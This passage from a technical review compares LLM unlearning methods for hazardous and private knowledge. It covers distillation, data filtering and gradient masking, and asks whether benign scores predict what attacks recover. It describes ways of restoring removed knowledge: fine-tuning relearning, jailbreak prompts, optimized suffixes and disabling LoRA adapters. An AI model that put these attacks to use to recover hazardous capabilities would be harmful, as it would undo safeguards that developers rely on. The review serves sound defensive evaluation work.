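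A further experiment supports the theory about directions. In models that already used CIR, removing the top 32 directions from the loss lowered accuracy after the cybersecurity attack from 37.2% to 31.6%. Removing 32 middle-ranked directions or 32 random ones made little difference, leaving accuracy at 36.9% and 37.6% respectively. Biology showed the same pattern with smaller differences.

Xiao and colleagues also designed an attack that fine-tunes the unlearned model until its activations on the known facts match the original model's. Gradient ascent failed completely, and the model returned to 58.6% on cybersecurity. The model unlearned using CIR with MCU reached only 28.7% on cybersecurity and 28.0% on biology. Ordinary fine-tuning had recovered more on cybersecurity and slightly less on biology, so access to the original model gave the attacker no consistent advantage. The attack is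 a useful check on whether the knowledge is easy to restore, although an attacker who already has the original model could just use it.

### When a selective edit still comes undone

CIR did not make every unlearning loss robust to attack. RMU with CIR kept MMLU accuracy at 64.1% on the cybersecurity task, but fine-tuning raised its forget accuracy from 28.0% to 50.5%. This could fit the 0.1% rule from Sondej and Yang, because the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.6%. But on the historical events, RMU with CIR raised that loss by 10%, and the attack recovered less than seven points. Low disruption may help, but it doesn't reliably predict how much an attack will restore.

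*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) is further evidence that an edit can be specific to its target and still be fragile. Across 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, those with larger internal changes specific to the target tended to recover more after relearning (a rank correlation of 0.65). This is partly because a model that has forgotten nothing has nothing to recover. But RMU, whose changes were mostly limited to the target, regained 27 points. The results for CIR suggest that avoiding the directions hazardous text shares with other text does more to prevent relearning than distorting only the representations of hazardous text.

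Both kinds require the developer to know what to remove. For WMDP, RepSelect and MCU use forget sets with three short sentences per test question, each restating the fact being tested. RepSelect's biology set covers 189 questions. In Che and colleagues' comparison, the developers had only passages from research papers and had to suppress any knowledge the test might cover. Removing a listed fact is easier, and a developer trying to remove a whole field of hazardous biology would need a far longer list.

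## Do distillation and data filtering outlast edits to a trained model?

RepSelect and CIR change which parts of a model are edited, but they still start from weights trained on the hazardous material. A developer can avoid those weights by training a fresh model to copy one that has undergone unlearning, or by keeping the material out of the training data.

In distillation, one model (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). The usual loss is

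$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $x$ is a piece of text. The teacher's weights affect this loss only through its probabilities. An unlearned teacher may still have virology in its weights, but if that knowledge doesn't affect its predictions on the training text, a student that starts from random weights has no way to learn it. The argument fails if the unlearning was incomplete. If the teacher still makes right answers slightly more likely than wrong ones, the student can learn the difference.

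### Two students with the same teacher

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested whether copying a perfect teacher is enough to make unlearning last. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English text alone. The English-only model was the teacher, because it behaves as a model that has unlearned Korean should. They then trained two students to match the teacher's predictions, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students matched the predictions almost perfectly.

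The researchers then fine-tuned the teacher and both students on Korean for 500 steps at ten learning rates, and reported the attacker's best result at each point. The student that started from random weights relearned Korean about as slowly as the teacher, while the one that started from the bilingual weights relearned it much faster. The same happened with 300-million-parameter models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

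The two students had the same teacher, loss and training text, so the difference must come from their starting weights. This directly supports Łucki and colleagues' objection to judging unlearning by outputs alone.

### Distilling an imperfect teacher

In practice a developer has no perfect teacher, so Lee and colleagues made imperfect ones with GradDiff, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains a model to give every possible next token equal probability on forget data. They distilled each teacher into a randomly initialized student of the same architecture. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained only on filtered data.

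RMU's student did less well on arithmetic, possibly because it had a worse teacher. A student copies any forbidden skill its teacher still shows, along with any damage from unlearning. The original model solved about 87% of the addition and subtraction problems and about 87% of the multiplication and division problems. The MaxEnt teacher solved 80% and 1.3%, while the RMU teacher solved 62% and 6.8%.

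Full distillation requires less labelling than data filtering, but it doesn't save compute, because each student trained for as many steps as a model trained from scratch. Filtering requires a decision about every document, whereas the unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

### Starting from a damaged copy

Lee and colleagues' cheaper version, UNDO, starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

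$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is a set of random weights like those used to initialize a network, $\alpha$ controls how much of the old model the noise replaces, and $\beta$ scales the noise. Setting $\alpha=0$ leaves the unlearned model unchanged, and setting both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1 replaces all its weights with random ones. At $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, each weight shrinks to 40% of its old value and gains a little noise. Distillation then trains the student until it reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on retain data or has gone through the pretraining data once.

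Damaging the model more slowed relearning but made repair take longer. For Korean, $\alpha=0.2$ was enough to slow relearning noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. UNDO resisted relearning better than SAM and RepNoise, and at its strongest setting it was about as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data.

The paper estimates that this setting uses 60% to 80% of the compute needed for retraining, but it measures compute in training steps. Each distillation step also runs the teacher, and a forward pass takes about a third as much compute as a full training step. With equal batch sizes, the true figure would be roughly 80% to 107%.

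The amount of noise mattered much less than $\alpha$, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work. This is surprising, because shrinking every weight by the same factor preserves their relative sizes, so it can't directly erase anything. It may help because the repair training then makes larger changes relative to the size of the weights.

### UNDO on hazardous knowledge

UNDO's advantage was much less clear on WMDP. When Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B after unlearning with MaxEnt or RMU, it slowed relearning in biology and cybersecurity. However, MMLU accuracy was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between robustness and general ability.

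The experiment used only $\alpha=0.25$ because the model couldn't recover from more damage. Its MMLU accuracy was 55% originally and 49% after repair at this setting. At $\alpha=0.35$ it recovered to only 37%, and at $\alpha=0.6$ it stayed at 25%, the score expected from random guessing.

The repair used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the two trillion in Gemma's pretraining data. In the Korean and arithmetic tests, repair at $\alpha=0.6$ used 35% and 20% of the pretraining data. For Gemma, those shares would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, over a thousand times what the researchers used. They expect a company with enough compute and its own pretraining data could do much better. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

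### Distillation into the same weights

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, also use distillation, but their student starts as an exact copy of the original model. For each token $x_t$ to be forgotten, they lower its score before the model converts scores into probabilities:

$$p_{\text{target}}=\operatorname{softmax}(z-\gamma\,e_{x_t})$$

The vector $z$ holds the original model's scores for all next tokens, $e_{x_t}$ is 1 for the token to be forgotten and 0 for the rest, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the unlearning. The student learns to match $p_{\text{target}}$. Subtracting $\gamma$ from the token's score multiplies its odds by $e^{-\gamma}$. If the original model gives the next token of a memorized passage a probability of 90%, $\gamma=3$ lowers the target to about 31%, and the other tokens share the rest in their old proportions.

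Dong and colleagues call UNDIAL robust because its training is stable. UNDIAL trains the model toward a fixed target, whereas gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. On a GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters, raising $\gamma$ from 10 to 30 lowered a measure of memorized text only from 0.019 to 0.013, and average accuracy on ordinary tests stayed at about 50%. Strong gradient ascent reduced the memorization measure to zero but cut accuracy to 40% and made the model's output repetitive.

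This stability doesn't protect against relearning. In tests by Sondej and colleagues, a model unlearned with UNDIAL and then fine-tuned assigned correct answers most of the probability that the original model had. In Korean and arithmetic comparisons by Lee and colleagues, UNDO was more robust than UNDIAL after both 40 and 500 steps of relearning.

The experiment with two students suggests why. A student that begins with the old weights can match a new target with small changes that leave most of the knowledge in place. Distillation seems to help only when the student has lost much of the old network before training starts.

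### Models that never read the material

Filtering removes hazardous text before pretraining. For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their simplest filter dropped any document containing at least two blocklisted terms, which removed about 8% of pretraining documents. A second version used the same filter for most of training, but in the final stage a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless.

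For their tests, the researchers removed WMDP-Bio questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. Such shortcuts are common in the benchmark. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full test, so a model with no relevant knowledge could score well above the 25% usually taken as chance. The researchers also scored the text of each answer separately, without showing the model the options.

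| Filter | Multiple choice | Answer text | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist, with classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models score at about chance when they can't compare the options. Their higher multiple-choice scores may come from shortcuts that remain in the questions, or from biology that the filter missed.

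The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP-Bio forget set for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this attack much better than unfiltered models protected by RR ("circuit breaking" in the paper), with or without LAT. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid RR but did not improve the filtered models' scores. Filtering did worse than RR with LAT in one case, when the attacker altered the activations and tested the model with multiple-choice questions.

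This attack was far larger than most in the unlearning literature, but small for a determined attacker. It took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs and used less than 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. The researchers think finding good training data would be harder, and note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost over \$200,000 to make. That may overstate the difficulty here, since the forget set consists of published papers, though dangerous material may be harder to find.

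The main weakness of filtering is that the model can still use information in the prompt. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from biology abstracts, then gave the tested models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well because they could still understand biology. Adding RR prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a helpful abstract. A search tool could supply the same information, although a person with that tool could also read the biology paper directly.

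Filtering also seems to work better against factual knowledge than against tendencies such as toxicity. Models trained on data with toxic text filtered out did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suggest that this is because a model needs precise information to answer a virology question but not to produce toxic text.

### Putting the knowledge in removable weights

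Filters miss some documents, and a model can learn from those that get through. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and delete that part after pretraining. Their method, SGTM (selective gradient masking), handles three kinds of text differently:

1. Text labelled as biology updates only the reserved weights.
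2. A sample of text labelled as harmless runs with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
3. All other text trains the whole network as usual.

Once the reserved weights specialize in a subject, unlabelled text about it tends to update them too. In a test on English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the language to remove, the rest of the network learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as it would have from about one million in ordinary training. The rest of the network learned even less in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

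Shilov and colleagues then tested ways of removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, and measured how many steps of fine-tuning it took to restore the original model's performance on biology text. The model recovered in 50 steps after RMU, 325 when a filter had removed only biology articles from the training data, and 350 with either SGTM or a stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology, equal to about two thirds of the biology in the original training data, so the attacker had to teach the model much of the subject again.

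SGTM's small lead over the weaker filter may come from its slightly worse general performance. When the researchers stopped training a filtered model early so that its general performance matched SGTM's, the two models relearned at the same rate in the later stages. The models were too small for WMDP, so the experiment measures how well they predict biology text, not whether they can answer hazardous questions.

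Larger experiments appeared in 2026. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the same general approach to models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, but it removes unwanted behaviours picked up in later training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) moves hazardous knowledge within mixture-of-experts models after pretraining. Its method, REX, compares how often the model uses each expert (a separate block of weights) for hazardous text and for general text, then copies the experts most skewed towards hazardous text. It trains the copies on hazardous text and the originals on general text, deletes the copies, and applies a light round of RMU to whatever hazardous knowledge remains.

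The original Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 83.2% on WMDP-Bio. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, an RMU model's score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, while REX's rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%. But Jin and colleagues fine-tuned REX with the removable experts attached and deleted them afterwards, so any hazardous knowledge that returned could collect in those experts and be deleted with them. This procedure is useful to a developer who wants to continue training before release. An attacker would fine-tune the released model, which no longer has those experts, and might also reverse the RMU step.

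### Who should pay for it

Filtering is easy to justify for a developer about to pretrain a model for open release. The most compute-intensive pipeline in *Deep Ignorance* added 0.83% to the training compute. SGTM adds more, and its paper gives both 5% and 6% as the figure for the Wikipedia model. The extra compute may be justified when labels are unreliable, or when a developer wants two models from one training run and will reserve the full version for trusted researchers. Resistance to relearning matters much less for a provider that keeps its weights private and offers no fine-tuning.

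Filtering the data for a finished model means training it again, which few developers would do to remove one subject. Full distillation takes at least as much compute. Distillation makes most sense for a company that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, because applying unlearning to the teacher first adds little compute. Lee and colleagues recommend this, but they tested only students the same size as their teachers, so they haven't shown that smaller students benefit too.

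Someone with a finished model and little compute can still edit it, as a RepSelect run takes 5 to 20 minutes. RepSelect's results are a reason not to dismiss post-training unlearning, but it has been tested only against fine-tuning attacks far smaller than the one used on the filtered models.

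## Do scores measured without an attack predict what an attack recovers?

Attacking a model takes extra work, so developers usually choose an unlearning method and its settings by benign scores, which are measured without an attack. That would be reasonable if a good benign score guaranteed that the knowledge would stay hidden under attack, or if the best method before an attack remained the best afterwards. The second could be true without the first, because an attack could raise every method's score by 30 points and leave the order unchanged.

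A high unlearning score measured without an attack clearly doesn't guarantee that a method will resist one. ELM scores 0.95 in the table by Che and colleagues, where 1 is ideal, yet tampering restored everything it had removed. It is harder to tell whether methods keep the same ranking when they are attacked.

### Eight methods ranked twice

The same table allows a rough test. The rankings below order the eight methods by unlearning score and, separately, by WMDP-Bio accuracy after the best tampering attack. Rank 1 is best, and tied methods share a rank.

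| Method | Rank by unlearning score | Rank after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 1 | 6 |
| ELM | 2 | 8 |
| PB&J | 3 | 3.5 |
| RMU | 4 | 2 |
| RepNoise | 5 | 5 |
| RMU+LAT | 6 | 3.5 |
| GradDiff | 7 | 7 |
| TAR | 8 | 1 |

Spearman's correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. With $a_m$ and $b_m$ as the two ranks of method $m$, and 4.5 as the average rank,

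$$\rho=\frac{\sum_m (a_m-4.5)(b_m-4.5)}{\sqrt{\sum_m (a_m-4.5)^2\;\sum_m (b_m-4.5)^2}}=\frac{-18.5}{\sqrt{42\times41.5}}\approx-0.44.$$

TAR contributes a lot to this result because it ranks last before the attack and first after it. Models unlearned with TAR or GradDiff can hardly write fluent text, so a developer would reject both methods. The rank correlation for the other six is −0.58.

The methods that looked better before the attack tended to do worse after it, but this result comes from one small table. Shuffling the ranks at random would give a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in four, for either eight methods or six. The negative correlation also depends on RR and ELM, which Che and colleagues trained through LoRA, and that may have made their edits easier to reverse. Without those two, the correlation among the remaining four usable methods is +0.32. The table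 gives no reason to trust the ranking measured without an attack once models are tampered with, but it is too small to show that the ranking reverses.

Prompt attacks give a different result. For the six usable methods, the correlation between unlearning score and accuracy after the best prompt attack is +0.49. Some agreement is expected because most prompt attacks changed the scores very little. RMU+LAT, for example, ranked last in unlearning both before and after the attack.

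### Forget Quality and prompt attacks

On TOFU, the usual score measured without an attack is Forget Quality, which compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the forgotten authors. For each question, the evaluator computes the ratio of the probability each model assigns to some wrong answers to the probability it assigns to a paraphrase of the right one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two models' distributions of these ratios, and Forget Quality is its p-value. A value near 1 means that the test detects almost no difference between the distributions.

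Gupta and colleagues computed Forget Quality for the four fine-tuned models that they went on to attack with rewritten prompts.

| Method | Forget Quality | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time on a model with no unlearning, so near-perfect Forget Quality came with a reduction in attack success of only about 13 points. The order of the methods is better preserved, with a correlation of +0.63, but that figure comes from four methods and depends mostly on RMU being last on both measures. The high attack success rate against RMU may be partly due to the judge's low threshold for counting a leak.

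The differences in Forget Quality are also smaller than they look. The test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and with 40 questions that gap can only change in steps of one fortieth. A p-value of 0.919 corresponds to a gap of five fortieths and 0.765 to a gap of six, so RMU is one question behind NPO. A p-value of 0.765 is far too high to be evidence that the two distributions differ. All four methods passed by the usual standard, and 40 questions are too few for the test to rank them.

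Gupta and colleagues give the example of the SimNPO model correctly naming an author's birthplace after a prompt that appealed to academic research. But the birthplace is Kuwait City and the author's surname is Al-Kuwaiti, so a model that had never seen the data could have guessed it. The biographies that other models recited nearly word for word are better evidence.

### A lead that survives rewording but not relearning

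The newer method BLADE led most of its benign comparisons, and its developers then attacked it in several ways. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, train the model to be uncertain about forget text, but only up to a point:

$$\ell_f=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\;\tau\log V-H(p_t)\big)$$

Here $H(p_t)$ is the entropy of the model's prediction for token $t$, $V$ is the vocabulary size, and $\tau$ is 0.7. The highest possible entropy is $\log V$, and once a token's entropy reaches 70% of that, the loss no longer pushes it higher. Between forgetting steps, the method repairs damage on the retain set and penalizes the model more heavily when the retain loss exceeds a fixed limit.

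The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B after unlearning two TOFU authors. The benign score is the harmonic mean of utility, one minus the probability of the correct answer, and one minus word overlap with that answer. The next column gives a similar score for paraphrased and otherwise altered questions. Higher is better in both. The jailbreak column averages results over two fixed prompt templates, and lower is better. PDU is another method that uses a constraint to limit damage to the retain set.

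| Method | Benign score | Altered questions | Jailbreak success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLADE | 0.808 | 0.851 | 2.5% |
| PDU | 0.690 | 0.827 | 8.7% |
| RMU | 0.576 | 0.790 | 26.3% |
| GradDiff | 0.564 | 0.794 | 30.0% |
| NPO | 0.560 | 0.790 | 22.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.553 | 0.786 | 26.3% |
| SimNPO | 0.240 | 0.684 | 50.0% |

The benign ranking predicts the ranking on altered questions very well (correlation 0.94) and the ranking under the jailbreaks fairly well (0.77). On a larger, three-billion-parameter model, PDU had slightly higher benign scores than BLADE when the developers unlearned 10 or 20 authors, and it also scored higher on the altered questions.

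These attacks are mild, and utility counts towards both of the first two columns, which makes those columns agree more. The agreement comes mainly from the top two methods and SimNPO. SimNPO leaked under attack because it had removed little of the knowledge to begin with. After unlearning, its model still gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.858. The four methods between the top two and SimNPO are too close to rank.

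Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also optimized a suffix for each of 25 questions, using the correct answer as the target. The suffixes extracted no answers from BLADE, one from PDU and seven from SimNPO.

Relearning removed BLADE's advantage. After one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set, its benign score fell by 69% on average, compared with 61% for PDU. Applying those percentages to each method's average score before the attack gives about 0.25 for BLADE and 0.30 for PDU, which would put PDU ahead. These results come from a single random seed, so the gap may not be reliable. Because the forget set contains the answers, some of the drop probably comes from new learning rather than recovery.

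They suspect that BLADE changes the model only just enough to hide the forget data. BLADE also has a simpler weakness. It trains only LoRA adapters, so switching them off restores the original model. Its developers count this as a practical benefit, but anyone who received the adapters as separate files could do the same without any training.

BLADE's benign score is somewhat suspect even before an attack. A model never trained on the two authors scores 0.655, well below BLADE's 0.808. It loses points because its plausible answers share words with the true ones, whereas BLADE sometimes responds to forget questions with meaningless tokens. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues argue that obvious nonsense is safer than a believable falsehood. That may be right for users, but it means a model can score higher by behaving unlike one that never saw the data.

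### The benign order depends on the score

It is harder to predict how methods will rank after an attack if evaluators disagree about how they rank before it. *OpenUnlearning* gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials on TOFU and scored forgetting, privacy and utility separately. The privacy score uses membership inference, which tests whether a model treats a text as part of its training data. The score is highest when the model treats the forgotten text as a model trained without that text would.

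| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the authors | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| IDK | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
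| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

GradDiff ranks first for forgetting but last overall, because it suppresses the answers so thoroughly that an observer can tell something was removed. Across all eight methods, the forgetting order and the combined order have a correlation of −0.63. Both orders come from measurements without an attack, and they disagree at least as strongly as the two rankings of Che and colleagues' methods do.

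Tuning matters too. SimNPO comes first here, but it was last in the BLADE comparison, where Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran it with default settings.

Wang and colleagues found that the best method also changes with the model and the amount to be forgotten. They compared six methods on TOFU after adjusting each model to keep a similar amount of the retain data. On Phi-1.5, NPO caused the most forgetting when the forget set was 1% of the data, and gradient ascent caused the most at 5% and 10%. On Llama-2-7B, GradDiff was best at 1% and 10%, and gradient ascent with a KL penalty was best at 5%.

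### Testing the metrics themselves

Some metrics measured without an attack may predict attack results better than others. Wang and colleagues tested this by scoring unlearned models before and after four attacks: jailbreaking, probing intermediate layers, relearning, and randomly replacing 5% of the words in the target text. They produced the models using four unlearning methods, two base models and three sizes of forget set. For each metric, they measured the linear correlation between scores before and after each attack.

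Extraction strength, which measures how much of an answer a model can complete exactly from its beginning, did best overall. If the model needs the first $k$ of an answer's $|y|$ tokens, the score is

$$\mathrm{ES}=1-\frac{k}{|y|}.$$

A model that needs the first 15 tokens of a 20-token answer to produce the rest scores 0.25. Relearning affected the metrics most, and ROUGE, a word-overlap score, was the least robust to it. Jailbreaking and random words had less effect.

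Extraction strength probably succeeds partly because measuring it already involves a small attack. The model is given the start of an answer, which is a known way to bring back suppressed knowledge, whereas ROUGE on a plain question is measured without this help. Extraction strength can still miss knowledge the model would express in other words, because the rest of the answer has to match exactly.

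The correlation in this test can be high even when an attack recovers the knowledge. If an attack doubled every model's score, for example, the correlation would be perfect. Each correlation also pools different base models and forget sets. It could therefore be high because one base model leaks more than the other both before and after the attack, even if the order of methods on each model changed.

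*OpenUnlearning* ran a larger test on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B. To see whether a metric detects knowledge at all, the researchers trained 30 models with the target facts and 30 without. A metric's faithfulness is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen model with the facts a higher score than one without them. They then attacked about 400 unlearned models, leaving out those that had lost more than 20% of their utility or that the metric didn't count as unlearned. If $m$ is the metric, with higher values meaning more knowledge, the scores for relearning ($R$) and 4-bit quantization ($Q$) are

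$$R=\min\!\left(1,\frac{m_{\text{ret}}^{\text{after}}-m_{\text{ret}}^{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{unl}}^{\text{after}}-m_{\text{unl}}^{\text{before}}}\right),\qquad Q=\min\!\left(1,\frac{m_{\text{unl}}^{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{unl}}^{\text{after}}}\right),$$

where "unl" is the unlearned model and "ret" is one trained only on the retain set. $R$ is low if the unlearned model regains the facts faster than the other model learns them. (The paper labels "before" and "after" the other way round, which would make $Q$ reward recovery, so this version follows its verbal description.)

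| Metric | Faithfulness | Relearning | Quantization | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Probability of paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (loss) | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

Exact memorization is the share of answer tokens that the model predicts correctly, and the truth ratio is the metric used to compute Forget Quality. Of the twelve metrics tested, the truth ratio is the most faithful but one of the weakest under relearning. This is consistent with the contrast between Forget Quality and attack success in Gupta and colleagues' results.

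Extraction strength again ranks first, but even its relearning score of 0.68 means that many unlearned models regained the facts faster than a model that had never seen them would have learned them. The faithfulness test shows only that a metric can detect knowledge nobody has tried to hide, because none of its 60 models had undergone unlearning.

It is also hard to tell whether a low $R$ comes from a weak metric or a weak unlearning method. If unlearning hides a fact and fine-tuning uncovers it, a metric that rises sharply has correctly measured what the model would reveal before and after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two causes, and try to reduce the problem by averaging over many models. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies similar relearning and quantization tests to metrics for models that process images as well as text.

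### What an ordinary test can rule out

A bad benign score is more informative than a good one. An attacker can always ask the plain question, so they can recover at least what the benign test reveals. A method that leaves most of the knowledge visible in that test can be rejected without an attack. Gupta and colleagues used benign scores this way to exclude two methods that work through the prompt and don't change the model's weights. By those methods' own measures, forgetting held up as the forget set grew, but their Forget Quality fell to about 0.001 and 0.006 when the set reached 20 authors.

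Adding reworded questions makes a test without an attack more useful and takes little extra work. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Phi-1.5 with 5% of the data, gradient ascent reduced extraction strength from 0.562 to 0.296 on the original wording, but only from 0.237 to 0.235 on paraphrased versions. The unlearning had affected little beyond the exact text.

Grading a model's written answers can also reveal severe damage that multiple-choice tests largely miss. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues used RMU to unlearn private details from Llama-2-7B-chat, its MMLU accuracy fell from 44.5% to 36.1%. A judge model graded the quality of its written answers to questions it should still have been able to answer, and the average grade fell from 1.95 out of 2 to 0.21.

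### Longer unlearning can look better and last less well

Scores measured without an attack can also mislead a developer choosing settings for a single method. While developing RepSelect, Sondej and colleagues found that longer unlearning runs scored better before an attack but worse after it. Their searches, which picked settings by the post-attack score, repeatedly selected runs of one or two passes through the forget set. They suspect that later updates are less durable than early ones, which is partly why they reduced RepSelect to a single update.

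They describe this as an early observation and give no figures, so it may not hold for other methods. Training for longer also differs from adding the safety margin that BLADE's developers want, because it doesn't necessarily move the model further from the knowledge it is meant to lose. If the pattern is common, a developer who saves several checkpoints and keeps the one with the best benign score, as Che and colleagues did, will tend to pick one whose unlearning is easier to undo.

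## Does resistance to one attack predict resistance to another?

Benign scores are a poor guide to what an attack will recover, so evaluators have to run attacks. They can't run every attack, and an attacker may use one invented after the developer tested the model. Testing would be much easier if a model's resistance to one attack predicted its resistance to the others.

Che and colleagues studied this question using all 65 of their unlearned models, not just the best one from each method. For each model, they recorded how much each of the eleven attacks raised WMDP-Bio accuracy. They used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in these increases, giving more weight to models with higher unlearning scores. Three components explained 89% of the variation. If the eleven attacks were unrelated and their results varied equally, three components would explain about 27%.

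The attacks may have less in common than this suggests. Most of the models are snapshots from eight stages of the same training runs, and an early snapshot that has forgotten little has little to regain under any attack. The weighting reduces this effect but may not remove it. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy far more than prompts did, and Che and colleagues centred the scores but don't describe rescaling them, so fine-tuning probably accounts for most of the variation. Three components could then explain most of the total variation while missing much of how the models differ under prompt attacks.

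Prompt attacks correlated strongly with one another, at 0.78 to 0.97 between pairs, so a model that resists one of them will probably resist the rest. Tampering attacks correlated less, both with one another and with prompt attacks. Even LoRA and full fine-tuning correlated less with each other than prompt attacks did with attacks on the activations. Pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia behaved much like the prompt attacks that don't use gradients.

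### An upper bound is not a correlation

An attack that correlates poorly with prompt attacks can still set an upper limit on what they recover. Fine-tuning gives a conservative bound if

$$P_{m,\text{tuning}}\ge P_{m,\text{prompt}}\quad\text{for every model } m,$$

where $P$ is the post-attack score. The fine-tuning score may then be much too high as an estimate of the prompt score, but it is never too low. A correlation instead measures whether the models that do worse under fine-tuning also do worse under prompts. Suppose fine-tuning brought every model back to 70%, while prompts brought them to anywhere between 25% and 60%. The bound would hold for every model, but the fine-tuning results would give no clue about which model was most vulnerable to prompts.

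In Che and colleagues' tests, the stronger of a LoRA attack and a full fine-tuning attack matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a private prompt attack that the researchers defending the models had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

The best checkpoints from the eight methods are an example of a bound that holds without a correlation. The checkpoint with the lowest WMDP-Bio accuracy after the attack is ranked 1.

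| Method | Rank, best prompt attack | Rank, best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 1 | 7 |
| RR | 2 | 6 |
| TAR | 3 | 1 |
| RepNoise | 4 | 5 |
| PB&J | 5 | 3.5 |
| RMU | 6 | 2 |
| ELM | 7 | 8 |
| RMU+LAT | 8 | 3.5 |

Tampering recovers more than prompts do from all eight models, by 29 points on average. But when the methods are ranked by final accuracy under each attack, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.16. Ranking them by the rise in accuracy instead gives +0.31. With eight methods, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

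A bound this loose is often not very useful. The original model's accuracy under the best prompt attack, 0.75, is also higher than any of these models' scores under prompt attacks, and an evaluator can measure it without attacking an unlearned model. Fine-tuning is informative when it recovers much less than 0.75, as with TAR. ELM returns to 0.71, so fine-tuning it adds almost no information.

The bound can also fail. Che and colleagues repeated the analysis on nine models tested for jailbreaks. Developers had trained eight of them to refuse harmful requests and the ninth to comply. Fine-tuning matched or beat the five standard prompt attacks on the eight but not on the ninth. It also generally did not beat Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs. Sondej and colleagues undid NPO's forgetting with five worked examples in the prompt, but Che and colleagues did not test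 the bound on NPO. Training a model specifically against fine-tuning might also make fine-tuning attacks less effective without weakening prompt attacks.

### Predicting the worst prompt attack

Che and colleagues also used linear regression to predict how much the most successful prompt attack would raise a model's accuracy. They fitted it on all but one unlearning method and tested it on the one left out. With four attacks as predictors, allowing some of them to be tampering attacks raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83.

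Part of that gain may come from having more combinations to choose from, because the comparison uses the best-performing set of four predictors. After the researchers set aside one of their six prompt attacks, they could choose four of the remaining five in only five ways. Adding six tampering attacks raises that number to 330, and the best of 330 sets will tend to beat the best of five even if tampering results contain no special information.

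Tampering results did not consistently improve predictions of the average prompt attack. Che and colleagues argue that their test may understate the value of tampering, because the two strongest prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, correlate at 0.88. Each therefore predicts the other well, but a new attack might resemble neither.

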